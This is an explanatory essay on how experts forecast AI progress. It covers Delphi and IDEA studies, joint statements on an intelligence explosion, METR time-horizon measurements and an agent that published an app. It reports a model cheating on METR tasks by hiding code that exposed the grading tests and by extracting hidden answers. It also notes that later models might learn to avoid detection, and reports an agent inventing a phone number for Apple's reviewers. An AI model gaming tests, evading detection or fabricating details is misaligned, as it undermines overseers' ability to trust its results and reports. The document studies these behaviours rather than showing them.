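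These are examples of convergence, or resistance, based on argument. Convergence by conformity would look the same on a chart. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody had to defer to a famous name. But everyone could see where the majority stood, and a person who is unsure may move towards it to avoid being the odd one out. The published comments can't show how common this was, because the researchers selected three to five for each risk, and people rarely write that they changed their answer to fit in. A future study could show half the experts only the charts and the other half only the arguments. If the first group converged just as much, the arguments would explain little of the convergence.

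### From a test score to a change in risk

The IDEA protocol is another method of questioning experts, but it does not aim for consensus. Researchers developed it mainly for problems in ecology and biosecurity, and its name stands for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then see each other's answers and discuss them, mostly to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

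In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, tried this approach on cyberattacks. Experts looked at results from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles for AI systems, and estimated how much an AI system that could solve particular puzzles would help an attacker. SaferAI's later risk models split an attack into parts, such as how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts estimate the effect of AI on each part, and a computer combines the estimates.

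Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a criminal gang's attacks succeed 10% of the time without AI. Five experts learn that a new AI system can solve puzzles that take a skilled team two hours, and estimate how often the attacks would succeed with the system's help.

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 28% | 28% |
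| 5 | 60% | 35% |
| Average | 27% | 22% |

During the discussion, the experts discover that expert 5 was thinking of repeated attempts against the same company, while the others were thinking of a single attempt. Expert 5 corrects their answer, and the others keep theirs. The final answers still range from 12 to 35%, which is a good result under the protocol.

If the gang makes 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs its victim £1 million, the average estimate implies that the AI system adds £120 million to annual losses. Expert 1's estimate implies an added £20 million, and expert 5's implies £250 million. The experts agree on the score and on what the question means, but differ by a factor of twelve on how much harm the score implies. Reporting only the average would hide this disagreement, so a report needs to include the range as well.

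The range also shows what to investigate next. Expert 1 may think real companies are much harder to attack than puzzles are to solve, while expert 5 may think the puzzles test the hard part of an attack. A trial on a realistic copy of a company's network could help settle the disagreement.

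## Joint documents: what AI experts sign together

In a survey or a Delphi study, each expert answers separately and the organisers report how much the answers agree. A joint document is harder to produce, because everyone who signs it has to accept the same sentences. AI experts have produced several since 2023, including a one-sentence statement about extinction and a paper with 22 authors. Most of the recent ones are about automating AI research. If AI systems build better systems, which then build still better ones, there could be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes years of progress in months or less.

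### A workshop that agreed on "possible"

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on automating AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is and how it ranks among the risks of AI, but that there was "broad consensus" that such scenarios are possible and that people should start preparing now.

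Someone who puts a scenario's probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both call it possible, so that part of the consensus reveals little about how likely the participants think it is. Their call for preparation is more informative, because it implies that most of them think the scenario likely enough to justify at least some precautions. The report's "low-regret" measures are fairly modest, such as emergency plans and better protection against cyberattacks. The participants did not agree on any strong policy recommendations.

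Six of the report's 14 authors organised the workshop or led the drafting. Another author is Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a leading sceptic, wrote the rival essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. He joined the discussion but, according to the acknowledgements, was unable to take part in the writing, so he did not help word the report's account of his side.

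### Four pictures of the same progress

Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues sketch four of these pictures.

In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research. It raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, and the faster progress soon removes any remaining obstacles. In the "fizzle" picture, AI also does a growing share of the research, but the extra research doesn't produce enough progress to keep the process going, and AI's abilities level off early. In the "expanding pie" picture, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of work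 that AI cannot yet do.

The remaining picture relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slow parts of a system limit the whole. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose coding takes up half of the time research takes, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research then goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

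An AI company's report of a tenfold gain in coding therefore fits all four pictures, which is why workshop participants doubted that evidence would settle the dispute. When a sceptic pointed out that AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a believer in fast progress could answer that the models would catch up once they had better software tools. When the believer pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, the sceptic could answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so faster progress on them only meant that AI would reach the next obstacle sooner.

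Either answer may be correct, but anyone who gives either one is treating the observation as about equally likely on both views. The likelihood ratio is then near 1, so they have no reason to change their mind. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research could soon do most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere would come some time after automation inside the companies, and governments could use that time. This dispute seems easier to test, since the two sides should expect different results when researchers measure how much data AI systems need to learn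 an unfamiliar task.

### Fourteen things to watch

Despite these doubts, participants agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable. They generated and ranked a long list. The report presents 14 of these indicators and marks those that seem especially easy to collect now and those that would be especially valuable.

| Indicator | Easy to collect now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
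| *General abilities of AI systems* | | |
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | yes | yes |
| Completing "messy" tasks, with vague goals or much context | | yes |
| Picking up new facts, skills and ideas while working | | yes |
| *Tests of AI research skills* | | |
| Software and hardware engineering | yes | |
| Conducting experiments | yes | |
| Coming up with ideas | | |
| Strategy and leadership | | |
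| *Signs inside AI companies* | | |
| How companies divide their R&D spending | | |
| Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks they delegate to AI | | yes |
| Which tasks AI research involves | | |
| Gap between the models they use internally and those they release | yes | |
| Pace of progress in AI research | yes | yes |
| Impressions of AI researchers | yes | yes |

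The three kinds of indicator have different weaknesses. Tests can give early warning, because an AI system usually has an ability before a company uses it, but they tend to use tidy tasks that are easy to mark. Signs inside companies reflect real work, but companies may not want to share them, and the signs may come late. For example, if AI took over research quickly, companies could sideline their staff before the employment figures changed.

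The four tests of research skill range from engineering at the lowest level to strategy at the highest. The authors knew of no test for the top two levels and warn that little evidence about them may appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long AI systems take to move through each lower level.

The indicator "which tasks AI research involves" was among the least favoured, receiving neither mark, but it may deserve more attention. It would show whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old, in which case the expanding pie picture is probably right, or run out of things to do, in which case it is wrong.

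### Eleven points between rivals

At the workshop, Kapoor and Larsen, joined by the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini, looked for questions about the near future on which the two strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. In November 2025 the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland represented *AI 2027*, while Narayanan and Kapoor represented the view that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

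The essay makes eleven points, five of them predictions and six about policy. Most come with a statement of what the authors still disagree about. The table lists seven of the points.

| Both camps agree that | *AI 2027* authors add | *Normal Technology* authors add |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong AGI" within a decade would not be a normal technology | It will more likely than not arrive by then | It needs slow feedback from the real world, so its arrival would mean their view had failed |
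| AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks soon | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how near automated AI research is | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They agree "only barely", with median dates from 2030 to 2035 | They do not expect it any time soon |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will quickly follow | Slow adoption will limit the pace, as with earlier technologies |
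| Nobody has solved alignment | Solving it is extremely important, because other controls will fail on superhuman systems | Other means of control will help to manage the effects |
| AI should not control critical systems | This might change once people have rigorously shown a system to be safe | No reservation |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automated AI research could well cause an explosion | Outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, could prevent one |

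Strong AGI here means systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The first row is an agreement about what would follow if such systems arrived, and it leaves open whether they will. A and B needed the same kind of agreement before they could use a shared indicator. If strong AGI arrives in 2030, neither camp can then say that this was normal.

Some of the predictions are weaker than they look. The authors believe it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for three leading models of 2025. (AI systems have since come close to the maximum score on several benchmarks.) They also write that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% can both accept such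 statements. The authors may therefore have some near-term disagreements that their search didn't find, though evidently none on which either side was eager to defend its view.

If the two camps really do expect the same things to happen over the next few years, whatever happens in that time will fit both views equally well. Their agreement about the near future makes it easier for them to work together, but it also removes the evidence that might have settled their argument early.

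Narayanan and Kapoor had explained part of the difficulty in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change people's minds about their thesis. The speed at which businesses adopt AI would therefore be much better evidence about their view than a benchmark score. But the two camps disagree even about how fast adoption is happening now. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the cruxes one of the *AI 2027* authors had identified were quite different from their own.

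At least one event should shift their views. A footnote in the Asterisk essay quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a continuing loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. They do not say how much more likely, or how anyone would recognise that AI had achieved it.

The essay ends by calling for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives, and says its authors are working on them together. It doesn't name any metrics or set a date. The earlier guide describes a related plan by Narayanan and Kapoor to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system. The system would identify when agents cross ability thresholds for large effects in various fields. The guide calls these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient, so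 agents could cross one without much happening.

Both camps want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their reasons differ, so this is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. The essay also records disagreement much as Beatty and Moore recommended, since each side helped write the account of its own dissent, which is easier with five people in two camps than with fifty in ten.

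### How 22 authors state their uncertainty

Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026). They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, but it goes through the things that might prevent one and describes how good the evidence is for each.

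| Possible obstacle | What the paper concludes | How it describes the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Would not prevent an explosion | Limited data, simplified models |
| Computing power for experiments | Unclear | Mixed |
| Data for training | Varies greatly between fields | Differs by field |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent one if automation is fast enough | Indirect |
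| Slow processes such as long training runs | Unclear | No direct evidence |

The estimate for diminishing returns depends on r, usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If r is 1.5, each doubling of the total effort takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

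Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress how uncertain the estimates are. The other four rows of the table cover what else could get in the way.

The paper rates each piece of evidence separately, much as the IPCC states its confidence in a finding. But the IPCC uses a fixed scale, while the paper's ratings, such as "preliminary" and "mixed", have no agreed meaning. The paper concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. This is a modest claim, because the fizzle and expanding pie pictures are also consistent with that evidence.

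Other sentences make stronger claims. The abstract says that AI systems are "on track" to take over most, and perhaps all, AI research within a few years. The main text is more cautious. It forecasts much more automation over the next few years and says readers should take even full automation seriously. Someone who expected progress to level off early could accept the main text more easily than the abstract.

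The paper asks governments to consider making companies report standard indicators to them and to outside auditors. The indicators have three purposes.

- To judge how likely an explosion is: how far each obstacle in the table holds back progress, and how companies divide their R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would allow better estimates of r.
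- To detect the start of one: what share of research contributions AI produces, and how fast the efficiency of AI software improves.
- To check on human control: how a company decides to use AI more widely in its own research, whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how people supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

This list and the workshop's both include the division of spending, the amount of work AI does and the pace of progress. The request for data on r is an improvement, because the explosion and fizzle pictures predict different values for it. Such data would do less to change the minds of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the main obstacles to lie outside the AI companies.

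The two documents also differ on how to get the information. Workshop participants were divided on whether reporting should be compulsory. Some officials already learn a good deal from companies informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to disclose. Chan and colleagues lean towards compulsory reporting, especially for the most advanced companies, but leave the threshold to policymakers.

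Hedges like these are easily lost when others summarize a paper. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports the authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. The paper uses "could", and Olson's article later adds that the authors consider it far from certain. A summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, keeps the "could" but omits the paper's admission that the evidence is sometimes mixed.

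### One sentence, a red line and a letter

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the shortest of these texts. It says that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", but gives no probability, date, cause or policy. Anyone who puts the risk at about 1% or higher and thinks reducing it is worth a lot of effort could sign, so the statement shows common concern and almost nothing else. It also names no indicator, so no later observation could show signatories that they should withdraw.

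The 2024 Beijing statement is more specific. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", was that an AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that all three have warned that this ability could threaten humanity's existence.

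Such a red line still lacks the measurement and stated response that would make it a threshold. It is also unclear how much human approval is enough. AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, with people's permission. If an engineer approves a thousand changes a day without reading them, signatories would presumably disagree about whether AI has crossed the line. A more exact rule would run into the difficulty that Field's interviewees described. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes one as saying that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for.

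*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, avoids the problem by asking for tools instead of limits. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories all work for leading AI companies. They numbered 1,134 on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later more than 1,300.

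Each step leading to this request is cautiously worded. The letter says that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and someone who thinks the companies are wrong could still sign that statement. It also says that the effect on progress is hard to predict, that there is "a real risk" of losing control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) assessed the letter's argument and lists the letter's first claim as companies being close to fully automating AI research, but the letter reports this only as the companies' belief.

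The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, admires its wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* because it let people sign even if they thought it too early to slow down. The letter separates preparing to act from acting, says "pace" where earlier campaigns said "pause", and does not spell out the full danger. He would have preferred a more explicit text, but thinks a stronger letter would have had fewer signatories.

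The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes comments that some signatories added, and they show how broad a range of views the wording allows. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

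All three could sign because building an option is a much smaller sacrifice than using it. They would probably disagree if someone proposed to slow AI down next month. The letter would not help them decide, because it doesn't say what evidence should trigger the use of the tools. It lacks the "only if" that made the conditional commitment between A and B useful.

### A report that prints the disagreement

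Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the report's first full edition, from 2025, as the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report lists Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor as contributors.

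The report can include all of them because it mainly summarises evidence and does not require them to reach one conclusion. For example, the 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and some see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This shows readers that the experts are divided, which the 2023 statement could not. It does not give the number who hold each view, so 90 of the 96 could see the risk as modest but worth attention.

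The report does identify some consensus. Bommasani's example is the risk of releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Experts disagree about how large this risk is, but they broadly agree that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

### Whether experts should aim for consensus

Bommasani argues that the AI field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no proper process for experts to form a consensus. He thinks the NeurIPS conference should create one. It could set up a standing working group, invite papers on disputed policy questions, and hold debates with surveys of its members before and after the conference.

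He expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's sustained work brought them together, and that people with fundamentally different views can still agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. He proposes starting with two practical questions: which tests of AI systems are trustworthy enough to use in law, and how to set the thresholds that decide which AI models a law covers. The Biden administration's threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Some researchers support thresholds of this kind, some call them a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

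Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. None of the joint documents about an intelligence explosion meets that definition, and the experts who signed them mostly do not claim otherwise. They agree on how to act before that evidence has accumulated. Bommasani's choice of topics is therefore sensible, since experts could test which evaluations work. He also concedes that a search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities, as the IPCC's critics complained, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

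Of the three charges critics can make against joint documents, the easiest to support is that the signatories are selected. The workshop was by invitation, and the 2026 letter was open only to employees of leading AI companies. Yann LeCun did not help write the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. A list of names also doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics expected obstacles to automated research more often than company researchers did, so a letter signed only by company employees is a poor sample of the field. But their support is more informative because they know their own systems best and many of them would lose money if their companies had to slow down.

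Some people contributed to several of these documents, so a minister who receives them all has heard from fewer independent experts than the number of documents suggests. Pachocki, Clark and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed the July letter and co-wrote the September paper. Larsen helped write both the workshop report and the essay with his rivals. Hinton and Bengio contributed to the Beijing statement, the international report and the September paper.

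A process open to everyone at NeurIPS would be more representative, but it would probably reach weaker conclusions. Field mostly contacted NeurIPS authors for his survey, and 43% of his respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. An open process would also still have conflicts of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that many participants work there, but he thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could handle these conflicts.

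The charge of vague wording is less convincing when a statement makes a narrow point precisely. The July letter clearly distinguishes between having the means to slow AI development and using them, but newspapers did not always keep that distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, begins by saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, and only then quotes the letter's actual request. Signatories of such a text should expect the public to hear a stronger version of it.

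For readers who want to know how large the risk is, the most serious problem with a joint document is that it hides how much the signatories' estimates vary. Suppose everyone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% or more would sign a certain warning. The document would be the same whether 1,000 signatories all said 2%, or 500 said 1% and 500 said 60%, although the average would be 2% in the first case and about 30% in the second. More signatures would not help readers tell these cases apart.

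A joint text could fix this by including everyone's estimates, without names if necessary. The Asterisk essay does this for three people's dates. The September paper, which has 22 authors, could have given the full range of their estimates for a well-defined event, such as full automation of AI research by 2030. But newspapers might report only the highest number, and some authors might then prefer not to sign.

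## AI indicators in use: ceilings, disputes and thresholds

The first indicator on the workshop's list is whether AI systems can complete tasks that take people a long time. METR has published a measure of this since March 2025, and its chart quickly became one of the most cited in AI. By the summer of 2026, the measure was no longer reliable for the best models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

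*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.

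For a task of length t and a system with a 50% horizon of h, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two values imply that b is about 0.6. The model should therefore complete 81% of one-hour tasks and 33% of forty-hour tasks. On the same curve it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure, so the last figure is only a sign of how much depends on the reliability a person needs.

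A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, 12 hours. It is not the time the system can work alone, since AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. Nor does it mean that the system can do any 12-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team behind *AI 2027* called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", because the horizon has doubled at a fairly steady rate. A sceptic can point to the gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes, or to how tidy the tasks are. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language summary of the original paper, observed that AI agents could not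 reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

### The slope is firmer than the level

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

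If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also add a different amount of difficulty for AI. METR had assumed that every doubling adds the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model's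 horizon could rise quickly through the easy range without its developers having discovered anything new.

### Eleven hours or 270

In November 2025 the indicator was still useful for judging risk. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to support METR's judgement that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

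To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails. As the models improved, it ran out of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set "nearly saturated". In May METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks take a lot of work to make because people have to be timed doing them first. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

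The next problem was cheating. In June METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

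| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by as much as a year and a half of AI progress. Each rule has an argument for it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding a hidden answer key also takes skill.

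METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. For this it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So when a decision depended on the indicator, METR had to decide without it, partly on the evidence of the company whose model it was judging. (OpenAI also had the right to review the text before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.)

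METR also took some comfort from how easy the misbehaviour was to spot, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. It said in advance that it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Someone else would take the same drop as good news, believing that the models behave better. METR says that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

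Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest version of the chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks needing judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

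This is an advance on the workshop's list, whose authors knew of no test for coming up with research ideas. But the camps still disagree. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on them, while anyone who expects an intelligence explosion can point to the exponential growth.

### Saturated tests

The joint essay in Asterisk described it as possible that AI would match experts on all the benchmarks it considered by 2027 or 2028. Results from 2026 don't cover every one of these benchmarks, but they suggest the forecast was, if anything, cautious. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that many prominent benchmarks have reached their ceilings within two years and that several of their replacements are close. They quote Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, which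 describes the model as saturating many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

Forecasters have been surprised too. One group measures the length of task that a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. This matters because people often supervise models by reading that reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly reached the ceiling of this test too.

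A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that had OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

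The lower score is better for comparing models, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve. Two people who agreed in 2025 to reconsider their views if AI passed 90% would have needed to name the harness. Otherwise, one could have changed their mind and the other not, and both could have claimed to be keeping their word.

Even an undisputed perfect score would not settle the main disagreement, because the camps differ on what a score implies outside the test. Kapoor and colleagues explain that scores can overstate ability because benchmarks need tasks with precise instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can most easily train a model by trial and error on such tasks, so scores rise faster than ability at work that can't be marked automatically. For example, software maintainers would reject many of the AI solutions that pass the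 tests in one popular set of programming problems. Scores can also understate ability, for example when a website's check for human visitors stops an agent that could otherwise do the task.

### Minutes inside the companies

The best evidence of what scores imply would come from real work, and some companies have begun to publish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

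A critical essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar figures from Google to calculate 80% horizons for real work inside the two companies, which are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times someone new to a project, while an expert who knows it might need only a tenth of the time. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains. Some of the rest may come from impossible requests, which strongly affect an 80% horizon. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The essay's figure for OpenAI already corrects for this, though the right size of the correction is uncertain.

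The essay makes a strong case that test scores overstate what agents do at work. It is less convincing as a reason to relax, because OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The essay's response is that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so each camp can again cite a figure from the same data.

OpenAI chose the tasks, estimated how long they would take people, and judged the results, so outsiders have to trust it on all three. Google's and Anthropic's series have the same weakness. OpenAI itself thinks governments should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators.

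### An app for breathing exercises

Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations," in which researchers give an agent one long, messy task in the real world, help it past incidental obstacles, and study the record of everything it did. They founded CRUX, a group of 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI, to run these tests regularly. Its members include Narayanan, Bommasani and the workshop report's lead author, Helen Toner.

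For the first experiment, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which were publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review by Apple's staff. The agent built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

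The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find the login details the team had given it, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

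One success proves that the agent can do the task but is weak evidence of how reliably it can do so, since even a system that succeeds only one time in twenty will sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to repeat and cannot rank models. They see the tests as early warnings, for which a single success is enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a better set-up might have worked.

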